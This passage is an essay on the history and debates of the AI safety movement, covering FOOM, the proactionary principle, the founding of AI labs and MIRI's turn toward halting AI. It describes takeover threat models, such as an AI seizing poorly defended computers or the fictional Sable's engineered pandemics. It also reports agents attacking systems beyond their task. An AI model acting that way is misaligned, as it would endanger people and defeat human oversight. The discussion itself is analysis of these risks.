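People can learn from early systems only if they have time, so a lot depends on how fast an AI could improve itself. Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed about this since 1998. That year, Hanson asked Yudkowsky what his forecasts were based on if he rejected comparisons with other kinds of growth. Yudkowsky answered, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work".

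Their main debate took place on a shared blog in late 2008. Yudkowsky expected that at some point an AI would "go FOOM". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him describing this as a local jump in ability, over weeks or hours, to a machine that could quickly deliver technology that would take people decades. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson attributed an even more extreme position to Yudkowsky, that a cheap, unnoticed machine in somebody's basement might become able to take over the world in a weekend.

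*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprinted the posts. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which finds a set of tools that are good at improving each other. It keeps the improvements to itself, uses the improved tools to make better ones, and emerges only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

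Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had the right idea decades early and the skill to carry it out, but it didn't take over anything. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

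Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak, and titled a later post "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". He argued that better software helped the team a little but left the inventors' brains unchanged, whereas an AI could improve its own intelligence. His precedent was the human brain, which let one species take over the planet while its nearest relatives got no share. Hanson accepted that a few early innovations had been winner-take-all, but argued that farming and industry had spread much more evenly, mainly because information leaked out more easily.

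An example shows why the returns on self-improvement matter so much. Two projects improve in rounds. The leader is one round ahead and has an ability of 110 points, and the follower has 100. The table shows their abilities 12 rounds later.

| What each round adds | Follower | Leader | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 220 | 230 | 5% |
| 10% of current ability | 314 | 345 | 10% |
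| A percentage that grows with ability (10% at 100 points, 20% at 200) | 1,966 | 5,830 | 197% |

In the top row, the head start gradually stops mattering. In the middle row, both projects grow fast and the leader stays exactly 10% ahead. A lead of one round turns into something like world domination only in the bottom row, which shows the kind of growth Yudkowsky expected once an AI could redesign itself.

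But the table assumes that the projects never learn from each other. If the follower ends each round by copying half of the leader's advantage, it finishes less than 0.1% behind, even with the growing percentages of the bottom row. So Hanson could accept an explosion in growth and still deny that one project would pull far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky's best answer is that rivals would have no time to copy a project whose decisive rounds happened overnight.

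Hanson listed 15 factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead, including leaks, shared standards and how much depends on a few crucial design choices. Yudkowsky objected to Hanson's use of the word "unfriendly", but agreed with every factor once Hanson reworded the sentence. He added others, such as how quickly a project's output becomes its own input, and pointed out that an AI that seized poorly defended computers on the internet could then defend them against other AIs. They still disagreed about how large each factor's effect was, which evidence could in principle settle.

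DeepMind's work on Go has since provided some evidence. In about two years, it took Go programs from never having come close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human. Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version, showed FOOM-like gains even without an AI rewriting itself. But Go is one narrow task. Hanson had already argued in *How Different AGI Software*, which discussed an earlier Go program, that an AGI would need skills as broad as a whole nation's, more than any one firm has, so a small team's success at Go shows little about how AGI will arrive.

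Some of Hanson's views also look mistaken now. In 2008 he praised Cyc, Douglas Lenat's long project to give a computer common sense by supplying it with huge amounts of knowledge. Lenat had concluded from his earlier program Eurisko, which also encouraged Yudkowsky's 1999 plan, that AIs learn slowly because they know so little. A commenter under *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argues that on Hanson's view deep learning should have failed, since it gets its abilities from general methods and a lot of computing power, without engineers building each skill separately. That seems mostly right, although the models also needed an enormous amount of human writing, which is closer to Lenat's point than to the idea of a clever program in a basement.

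The philosopher David Thorstad has also taken up the argument about returns in his case against an intelligence explosion. *Summary*, an outline of that case, cites an estimate that the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold over several decades. Ideas get harder to find, and the slowest part of a process can hold up the rest. An AI that researches faster than people would face the same problem, though it might still overcome it if its research sped up by more than ideas got harder to find.

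So far Hanson looks closer to right about who would build advanced AI, since several large companies have stayed fairly close together and no hidden project has left them behind. Yudkowsky looks closer on what they would build. General-purpose learning went much further than Hanson expected, and AI companies now use their models to help develop the next ones, though how strong that feedback loop will get is an open question. Even if Hanson is right that no single project will dominate, a thousand firms with superhuman machines could push humans aside about as thoroughly as one could. The computer scientist Mark Miller also favours keeping power spread out, and he debated this with Yudkowsky for four hours in Foresight Institute's *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller*, subtitled "Similar premises, opposite conclusions".

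### The Proactionary Principle

Max More's objection began with medicine and pesticides. In February 2004 the Extropy Institute announced the Vital Progress Summit, an online meeting to counter *Beyond Therapy* and the precautionary principle, according to the institute's *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release* (2004). *Beyond Therapy*, a report by President Bush's bioethics council, raised concerns about using biotechnology to improve people. Stronger versions of the precautionary principle call for measures against any activity that threatens health or the environment, even before science has established the harm, and require the people behind the activity to prove that it is safe.

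More turned the discussion into a rival principle. The first public draft by More, in *The Proactionary Principle*, has seven rules, which in shortened form are:

1. People's freedom to innovate is valuable, so anyone who wants to restrict it must make the case.
2. Judge risks by the available science, not by popular perception.
3. Deal with known threats before hypothetical ones.
4. Treat technological risks on the same basis as natural ones.
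5. Count what people lose by giving up a technology.
6. Restrict an activity only if the harm is both likely and severe, and keep the restriction in proportion.
7. When choosing between restrictions, put people before other species, and give priority to threats that are immediate, more certain or irreversible.

More thought that the precautionary principle compares the worst thing a technology might do with an imaginary world in which doing nothing causes no harm. Regulation can also kill, for instance by keeping a country poor. He wrote that the principle would have stopped chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays if it had been applied in the past. He revised the rules for the mailing list in November 2005, when he was halfway through a book built around them (More, 2005). In a later version, he added that decision makers should set a date to review each decision.

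The 2004 draft doesn't mention artificial intelligence, and its rules conflict when applied to superintelligence. Extinction is irreversible, which counts in favour of restriction under rule 7, but in 2004 it was also distant and hypothetical, which counts against restriction under rules 3 and 7. More says that being proactive involves "learning by acting". That works for pesticides because the survivors of a mistake can correct it. It also works for AI if Goertzel is right that the early systems will be harmless enough to learn from, but not if Yudkowsky is right that a mistake would leave no survivors.

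Three months after the summit's announcement, the Singularity Institute set out a policy of requiring proof before any dangerous project, which is close to the demand More had just attacked. Both organisations were full of transhumanists who wanted to abolish ageing, but they had adopted nearly opposite rules about who has to prove what.

More has since applied his approach directly to AI, in a 2023 essay that set "existential opportunity" against existential risk. The futurist David Wood, who takes More seriously, complained that the essay left humanity with two choices, to stop advanced AI out of fear or to hurry towards its benefits. Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, rejected that as binary thinking. His criticism seems fair, since someone can value the opportunity as highly as More does and still want to improve the odds of a good outcome first.

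In his more recent writing, More puts less emphasis on hurrying than you might expect. He published "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" in June 2025 and "The Non-Singular Singularity" that August, both in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*. A reader quotes a line from the series in which More says it is important to discuss whether to expect an intelligence explosion, and whether people can keep accelerating change while avoiding one. He has doubted a sudden explosion since 1998, and here he also seems to think that avoiding one might be desirable.

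At the January 2026 discussion he argued that everyone alive is dying of ageing and AGI could help, so the harm of not building it should be counted too. He also thought that really stopping AI would require a worldwide authoritarian regime, which he considers a grave threat in itself. He found Yudkowsky's scenarios compelling as stories but not as proof, and he asked why many AIs, trained differently and under different pressures, would all end up hostile to people. Yudkowsky answered that a machine with a thousand objectives, none of them friendly to you, will behave from your point of view like a machine with one. He gave the example of Bill Gates, who wants many things but isn't going to give you a billion dollars.

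That is a good reply to the idea that complicated goals are automatically kind. It is weaker against More's point about many different AIs, some of which might care about people a little or find it worthwhile to trade with them. More also said that language models were running into limits and hadn't done anything truly novel. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so that part of his case no longer holds.

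In *Human+ AI*, on the organisers' page, Vita-More made a related complaint, accusing Yudkowsky of treating speculation as prediction and of ignoring the feedback and oversight that shape real systems. Yudkowsky thought that the panel had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences". That is mostly true, and More would presumably accept harsh restrictions if he expected everyone to die without them. But More also puts a high value on liberty, and his burden of proof is a rule for what to do while people still disagree about the facts, rather than a factual claim. With superintelligence, they may still disagree when it is too late for the answer to help.

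### Machines as heirs

Moravec, a pioneer of robotics at Carnegie Mellon University, thought that machines replacing people could be a good outcome. In *Mind Children* (1988), he argued that people pass on much more through culture than through their genes, and that intelligent machines would inherit this culture and so be our descendants in the way that matters most. He expected them to work for people for a while and then leave to seek their own fortunes, as grown children do, while humanity faded away.

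Moravec attacked the hope that superhuman machines would stay in human service, though he wasn't answering Yudkowsky, who was a child when the book came out. A commenter on the 2008 post quotes him calling Eric Drexler's vision of the future "absurdly anthropocentric". Drexler imagined machines millions of times more intelligent than people, all existing to keep humans in luxury. Moravec thought this ignored the potential lost by keeping them "so totally enslaved".

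De Garis, who worked on artificial brains and sometimes collaborated with Goertzel, was much grimmer. In *The Artilect War* (2005) he predicted that a war over whether to build "artilects", machines with godlike intelligence, would kill billions of people. It would be fought between "Cosmists", who want to build artilects even at the risk that the machines exterminate humanity, and "Terrans", who would kill the Cosmists if necessary to stop them. De Garis was torn, but he counted himself a Cosmist because he thought that creating something so far above humanity mattered more than humanity's survival.

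De Garis agreed with Yudkowsky that superintelligence might kill everyone, but thought building it might be worth it anyway. They disagreed about whether a magnificent machine civilisation would make up for the deaths of everyone alive, which is a question of values that no experiment could settle.

Yudkowsky understood the attraction of this view because he had once defended the "Shiva-Singularity" in much the same spirit. He later gave up the assumption that the machine would be better than the people it replaced. In a 2009 essay, "Value Is Fragile", he argued that a future whose makers hadn't inherited human values in detail would contain almost nothing of worth. On his account, humanity's likely heir is a paperclip factory, with no curiosity or friendship and possibly nobody to enjoy it. Even someone happy to hand the universe to wiser beings could find that outcome horrifying.

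The dispute is partly about facts as well as values. Moravec's picture of humans as proud parents of machines depends on the machines having lives worth living, and orthogonality means that intelligence alone doesn't ensure this. Human children also share most of their parents' emotional make-up from birth, while an AI might not, and it might have a use for the matter in human bodies.

The complaint about slavery is harder to dismiss. In the comments on the 2008 post, one person argued that you can't enslave a being by creating it with certain desires and then letting it follow them. Another asked whether that would excuse engineering a race of people to want to be servants. A third said that if Yudkowsky's parents had been able to fix his values to match their own, he would never have taken the path he did. Nesov answered that Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Yudkowsky's plan for an AI guided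 by what people would want on reflection, could still lead to free machines if those wishes favoured them. But believers in machine rights object to leaving that decision to humans.

Yudkowsky is open to humanity changing. In January 2026 he said he had some hope for making humans smarter, because many of them start out friendly and you can check whether they still are. He could imagine a hundred "extremely paranoid" people, copied into computers, carefully improving one of the group and watching what changed. They might end up as strange as anything Moravec described, but they would have started out caring about people.

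At the same event, Sandberg offered a more hopeful comparison from biology. Natural selection selects only for spreading genes, he said, but humans completely escaped its control and turned out far richer than that goal. He suggested that AIs might outgrow their makers' aims in a similar way. Yudkowsky replied that nature is wonderful but also pretty horrifying, and that he didn't want to bet on a blind process.

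Moravec has left the debate, but others still use his vocabulary. The reviewer in Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), who is openly pro-AI, wants people to treat AIs as conscious persons, "our mind children", and to compromise with them. Vita-More calls a similar idea "bilateral alignment", in which people also give some weight to what the machines prefer. Both hope for coexistence, a position far from de Garis's.

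Some accelerationists would even accept humanity being superseded. In *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, a 2026 interview, Liron Shapira's guest gives a 30% chance that superintelligence will supersede humanity and says he is fine with it. But he and Shapira also disagree about orthogonality, the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so his acceptance relies partly on a forecast of what a superintelligence will want.

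## How did the same network help to start the AI companies?

Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind two years after telling Yudkowsky that someone else would build powerful AI first. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first major investor, was also one of the Singularity Institute's main donors, and Yudkowsky had introduced him to the company. OpenAI and Anthropic have looser ties to the institute.

The table grades these links. "Direct cause" means someone supplied money that a project ran on. "Introduction" means someone brought together people who then made their own decision. "Influence" means someone's ideas affected a founder's choices, and "acquaintance" means contact with no known effect.

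| Link | Company or project | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's grant, 2008 | OpenCog | Direct cause |
| Yudkowsky introduces Demis Hassabis to Thiel, 2010 | DeepMind | Introduction |
| Jaan Tallinn, an institute donor, buys a small stake | DeepMind | Direct cause, but minor |
| Yudkowsky's writing interests some of the founders in AGI | OpenAI | Influence |
| Tallinn leads the first funding round, 2021 | Anthropic | Direct cause, through a donor |
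| Dario Amodei joins a phone call about the institute, 2011 | Anthropic | Acquaintance |
| Christopher Olah, a future co-founder, speaks at a Singularity Summit, 2012 | Anthropic | Acquaintance |

### Thiel's money and the Singularity Summits

The institute raised about $9,000 in March and April 2004. From 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006, Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, matched other people's gifts up to $100,000, according to Timelines, and donors gave enough to claim all of it. He joined the institute's board of advisers in the last week of the campaign. He, and later his foundation, remained important donors until 2015.

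Thiel, Yudkowsky and the futurist Ray Kurzweil also started the Singularity Summit, which first met at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. The speakers included Bostrom, Drexler, Max More and the environmentalist Bill McKibben, so the programme doesn't show who agreed with whom. The institute held a Summit every year until 2012, when the speakers included Vinge and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

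On 6 December 2012 Singularity University, an educational organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded, announced that it had bought the Summit. Joshua Fox, who welcomed the sale, thought the event had always been "off-topic" for the institute. Singularity University did not continue the tradition. Within two months the institute had dropped "Singularity" from its name, and it soon cut back on publicity to concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

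The institute also funded an attempt to build AGI. Goertzel became its director of research in 2007, and the next year an institute grant helped to start OpenCog, his open-source AGI project. His company, Novamente, donated the code and designs it had developed since 2001, and Google funded eleven interns to work on the project that summer.

This seems hard to reconcile with Emerson's 2004 policy of requiring proof before any dangerous project. Yudkowsky was publishing his posts about not being ready in the same year. Perhaps nobody at the institute thought OpenCog was close enough to AGI to be dangerous. The institute lost interest in the project after Emerson left in early 2009, and Goertzel gave up the research post in 2010. OpenCog is the clearest case of the institute helping to create an AI project, but it had little effect on the field, and none of today's leading models descends from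 it.

### DeepMind

In 2010 Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, wanted to build AGI with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, but few investors were interested. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that all three had some connection to Yudkowsky, who introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Hassabis had prepared for a year and planned to use Thiel's love of chess to get his attention. At a party in Thiel's San Francisco house, he found a chessboard in the living room. Thiel and his venture capital firm soon agreed to invest £1.4 million, roughly $2.25 million.

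In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say the introduction took place at a conference their institute organised. They probably mean the Summit of 14–15 August 2010, where both Hassabis and Legg spoke. Both accounts can be true if the party was for Summit attendees.

The Singularity Institute may have helped DeepMind more by getting its investor, Peter Thiel, used to the idea of AGI than by arranging the meeting. Demis Hassabis prepared for a year for that conversation and might well have reached Thiel some other way. But in 2010 very few rich people would have taken a pitch for AGI seriously, and Thiel had been supporting an institute devoted to it for more than four years.

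Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to create Skype, funded both the people warning about AI and the people building it. In the winter of 2010–11, he and Edwin Evans, an early donor to the institute, matched gifts to it up to $125,000. Tallinn has said that his investment fund missed DeepMind's first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company. Google bought DeepMind for $650 million in 2014, which would have made a 1% stake worth $6.5 million. In 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. An investor who fears AI can hope to influence how a lab behaves, but his money also funds the work he fears, and a 1% stake gives him little influence.

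DeepMind's founders believed that understanding the risks of AGI made them the right people to build it. Suleyman told Metz and colleagues that he saw no contradiction between worrying about the technology and building it, because the goal was to reduce the dangers, not to pause the work. When Google and Facebook both wanted to buy the company, the founders asked them to promise no military use and an independent board to oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the conditions, so they sold to Google. They gave up the independence that Hassabis thought was their best protection, because they could no longer compete with the largest companies for staff.

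### OpenAI and Anthropic

Hassabis also made Elon Musk worry about superintelligent machines. They met about two years after the party, at a conference run by Thiel's investment fund, and later had lunch at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars so that people could escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow them there. Musk had not thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

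Google's purchase of DeepMind left Musk with no control over the company. At his birthday party in July 2015, he quarrelled with Larry Page, Google's chief executive. Page expected people to merge with machines and thought that when many kinds of intelligence competed, the best would win, a view close to Moravec's. He called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans. Later that year Musk and Sam Altman, who ran a start-up programme, founded OpenAI with several researchers.

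Altman had already argued for a rival lab in an email to Musk that May, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

In a post of 3 February 2023, reproduced by the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He added that Yudkowsky had got him and many others interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Two months earlier, Yudkowsky had recalled that they had never met, so any influence on Altman came through writing or other people.

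Dario Amodei led OpenAI's work on GPT-3, a large language model released in 2020. He thought OpenAI had become too commercial after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. He and some colleagues tried to persuade the board to remove Altman, failed, and left. In 2021 about fifteen engineers and scientists started Anthropic, which they meant to run with much tighter controls.

Transformer's *Book Review*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes Amodei as an early acolyte of the rationalist and effective altruist movement that Yudkowsky helped to create. (Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.) Amodei had little known contact with the institute itself. In May 2011 he was on a call in which Tallinn and Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, discussed the institute's work. A year later Karnofsky explained publicly why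 GiveWell did not plan to recommend it.

Amodei gives a different account of his motives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he started out as a biologist hoping to find treatments for disease, joined the AI field in 2014 to speed that work up, and came to see the risks soon afterwards. The 2011 call suggests that he had heard about the institute's worries before then, but not that they persuaded him.

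Fear of a technology has repeatedly led people in this circle to build AI. Someone who believes that the first superintelligence will settle everyone's future has a strong reason to care who builds it. If they distrust whoever is ahead, they also have a reason to start another lab. DeepMind's founders trusted themselves with AGI, Musk didn't trust Google with DeepMind, and Amodei didn't trust Altman with OpenAI. Yudkowsky had reasoned this way in 2000 about nanotechnology, which he hoped to beat with an AI of his own.

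### Did the movement speed up what it feared?

Put as an argument, the charge against the safety movement is roughly:

1. People worried about superintelligence spread the idea that it was possible and enormously important.
2. This drew founders, researchers and investors into AGI earlier than they would otherwise have come.
3. Their companies brought AGI closer and raced one another.
4. On the movement's own view, having less time to prepare makes disaster more likely.
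5. **So** by its own standards, the movement made things worse.

Yudkowsky accepts much of this. He and Soares write that they now regard some of the institute's effects "with ambivalence or regret", and give the DeepMind introduction and Altman's remarks as examples. They don't say that the institute did more harm than good. They also point out that before any of today's AI companies existed, people who wanted to build AGI already knew that the institute's warnings were the ones they had to dismiss.

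Transformer is harsher, saying that Thiel's investment helped to launch the race Yudkowsky had spent years warning against. A forum post, *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, describes less direct forms of help. Careers advisers recommended jobs at the labs, and thinkers from Bostrom's institute at Oxford went to work at DeepMind. Musk attended a 2015 conference on AI safety before co-founding OpenAI. The post also raises the question of what would have happened without the money, which is hard to answer.

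Altman's testimony is only partly reliable. Yudkowsky had been criticising companies like his, and telling a critic that he did more than anyone to cause the problem is a good way to embarrass him. The claim is also hard to believe, because Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies current AI systems, surely did more. But Altman knows why he helped to start OpenAI, so his narrower statement about that decision deserves weight.

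### Would it have happened anyway?

The usual reply is that scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power, would have happened without Yudkowsky's writing. The best evidence for this is that companies were already bidding for Hinton in 2012. He and two graduate students at the University of Toronto had trained a neural network to recognise everyday objects with surprising accuracy. Baidu, the Chinese internet company, offered them $12 million to join it. Hinton then held an auction between Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, which dropped out early. He stopped the auction at $44 million, while the price was still rising, because he wanted to work for Google.

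None of these large bidders needed the Singularity Institute to tell them that AI was valuable. In late 2015 Musk argued that OpenAI should announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters for DeepMind. Suppose that without Thiel there was a 20% chance each year that someone else would fund a similar lab. The average wait would be 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 years. Now suppose that Hinton's result raised the chance to 70% from the third year on. The chance that nobody has come forward is 80% after one year and 64% after two, so the average wait is

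1 + 0.8 + 0.64 ÷ 0.7 = 2.7 years

and the field as a whole would lose less time than that, since other groups would have kept working.

The charge is stronger against OpenAI. Google had the staff and money to release a chatbot first, but it rushed out its own only after ChatGPT succeeded. Google might have moved more slowly without OpenAI, which was founded partly out of fear of Google. But a team at Baidu published measurements in 2017, three years before GPT-3, showing that errors fell predictably as data and models grew. This suggests that others would have found the case for scaling, though perhaps not that they would have risked a company on it.

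Better evidence could narrow this down. DeepMind's early correspondence might show whether any other investor was close to a deal in 2010. Interviews with early staff at all three companies could establish how many would have worked on AI anyway, and on what. Historians could also look for groups with no ties to this network that were moving towards large language models before GPT-3 became public. Companies that built them afterwards are much weaker evidence, because they had an example to copy.

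From what is known now, the network probably helped DeepMind and OpenAI start when they did, and fear of AI gave several founders a reason to compete. It is much less clear that this will bring superintelligence more than a year or two sooner. Whether a year or two matters depends on how long the safety problem takes to solve.

Some defenders argue instead that somebody was going to lead the field, and that it is better led by companies whose founders worried about AI from the start than by ones that never thought about its risks. This can be true even if the founders had no effect on how fast AI developed. But it requires their companies to behave differently from whichever ones would have taken their place, and commercial pressure may prevent that.

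### Anthropic's delay

Amodei has tried to hold both views. He thinks Anthropic can reduce the total risk by competing, because customers and recruits reward good safety practices and other companies then copy them. He calls this a "race to the top", but admits that it works better for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

By September 2026 Amodei thought the field was moving too fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He still thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because studying the dangers of the models available then was, he wrote, like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. This resembles Legg's old case for learning about safety from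 a real system, except that Amodei now thought the systems were informative enough to justify slowing down.

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei wanted the time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it acts on human values and intentions. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects that included alignment.

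He disagreed with MIRI, which by then held that everyone should stop. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first, though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he also asked for laws that would block the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless safety had kept up. Yudkowsky had opposed any such regulation in his plan of 2000.

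*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may have set Anthropic back, but a delay at one company probably does much less to slow the field, because its rivals can keep training.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) had already objected to Amodei's September essay on other grounds. He noted that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while winning the race, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. A leader can gain from rules that keep competitors from catching up. That is a good reason not to leave the rules to Amodei, but it doesn't make his proposal wrong, and his plan does include outside evaluators with access much like an employee's.

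Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei barely argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk, but Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If those talks failed, he would have the United States resume research and go as slowly as it could without losing.

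## When did AI safety come to mean slowing down?

For most of the movement's history, few people who feared superintelligence would have backed Lifland's call for a pause. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who has known Yudkowsky's circle for many years, writes in *Against SURA* (2026) that until about 2023 the conventional wisdom in AI safety was that a global pause had only a slim chance. He thinks the mood changed when ChatGPT got the general public's attention.

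Yudkowsky broke with his old allies twice, about twenty years apart. Around 2003 he decided that nobody should build a superintelligence before knowing how to make it safe. In the years that followed, he feared AI about as much as anyone did but saw little use in banning it. By 2023 he had decided that nobody would learn how to make superintelligence safe in time, and that governments should stop everyone from trying to build it.

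### Twenty years of planning to build it

The Singularity Institute did not become more favorable to regulation when it first changed its mind about AI. It still hoped to build the first superintelligent AI itself, and the institute, later renamed MIRI, kept that option open in its tax filings as late as 2015.

If banning AI is hopeless, someone will build it whatever the law says, and people can only influence who builds it and how well. In his 2008 chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky sorted plans for survival by whether they need cooperation from everybody, most people, or one capable group. He thought plans that need everybody were unworkable. A ban on AI looks like one of those, since a single defector can ruin it.

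Yudkowsky was still saying much the same in the mid-2010s, when the science journalist John Horgan interviewed him for Scientific American in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. Horgan asked what he would do as King of the World. Yudkowsky answered with what he called the libertarian test, which is whether your first thought on gaining power is of laws to pass or to repeal. He said he wasn't an absolute libertarian, but he started with repeal. He wanted an unemployed person to be able to drive you to work for five dollars without losing benefits or needing a business licence.

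AI came last, after a long list of economic reforms that he hoped would earn his government some goodwill. He proposed a Manhattan Project on an island, with pay to match the top hedge funds, where researchers could share results without publishing them, which he thought would bring the end of the world closer. He didn't propose a ban. Without magical powers or "an utterly unshakeable regime", he couldn't see how any law he might reasonably decree would delay AI for very long "on a planet where computers are already ubiquitous".

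Even when answering a hypothetical question about absolute power, he thought he would be working to an unknown deadline. He also told Horgan that outcomes weren't good by default but that hard work could make them good, and MIRI was supposed to be doing some of that work.

### Giving up on the research

In December 2020, MIRI told its supporters that the main research programme it had begun in 2017 had made too little progress and that it was looking for a new direction.

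In a post on 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced a new strategy for MIRI, "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) calls the post "ostensibly" an April Fool's joke and quotes its opening claim that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard".

The post has a serious idea in it. Yudkowsky proposed to measure dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so that each doubling of the odds earns one bit:

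dignity gained = log₂ (odds after ÷ odds before)

Eliezer Yudkowsky's measure of "dignity" gives the same credit for raising humanity's chance of survival from roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500 as for raising it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50. He wanted to give people a reason to keep doing careful, honest work when they no longer expected to win, and to make them less tempted by desperate schemes.

Yudkowsky had thought both the research and bans were hopeless, and someone who believes that may just carry on and hope to be wrong instead of calling for a ban. By his own account, the reaction of people outside the industry gave him "a tiny flash of hope". Friends told him that when these people first heard AI might kill everyone, they tended to say that maybe nobody should build it. He found this saner than anything he had heard in twenty years of arguing with people in the field.

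### "Shut it all down"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause their largest experiments for six months. Yudkowsky didn't sign it, because he thought it asked for too little. He explained what he wanted in an article for Time that month.

He reasoned that it had taken more than sixty years to get from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. By safe he meant only that it wouldn't kill literally everyone. He also argued that researchers couldn't proceed by trial and error, since the first serious error would leave nobody alive to learn from it. On those assumptions, six months would be far too short.

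He therefore asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Governments would shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the chips that train AI models, and track every GPU sold. They would cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike. He thought preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of such an exchange to stop large training runs.

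Hostile accounts often misreport that last part. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a scornful review in the New Statesman, says Yudkowsky talked of "nuclear strikes on data centres". Yudkowsky's proposal was alarming, but it was for conventional airstrikes, with some risk that the conflict would escalate. Watkins also says he rejects the possibility that AI could ever be aligned, but Yudkowsky estimated that alignment would take thirty years or more.

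MIRI made the new position official in its strategy update of January 2024. Its supporters had until then mostly funded mathematical research, but MIRI now put policy work first, public communication second and technical research third. Its main aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It kept some researchers on alignment but had grown less hopeful that their work would succeed unless governments gave them more time.

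Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, set out the case that MIRI's staff now make to the public. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, are among the authors. In outline:

1. AI progress won't stop at the human level.
2. A superintelligence will very likely behave as if it has goals.
3. They will very likely be the wrong goals.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.
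5. **So** governments need to prevent anyone from building one, and a sufficiently aggressive policy can still do it.

Premise 1 is well supported. Bensinger and colleagues point to Go, and AI has since passed expert level in many other kinds of work. The argument depends most on premise 3, which is much harder to check. Orthogonality doesn't make bad goals likely, so the evidence has to come from how companies train these systems. Bensinger and colleagues limit their forecast accordingly, saying that extinction is the expected outcome if researchers use anything like today's methods and understanding.

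The book-length version, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out in September 2025. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies don't understand the software they are making, and that the work is closer to alchemy than science. Three chapters tell the story of Sable, a fictional AI that reduces the human population with engineered pandemics. In *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, Albergotti (2025) asked Yudkowsky about the tone. He said that it might put some people off, but that someone had to say what was happening "and then see how the world responds".

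The book's policy is in some ways stricter than the one in Time. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring, or to publish research on more efficient AI techniques.

### What became of Nonsuppression?

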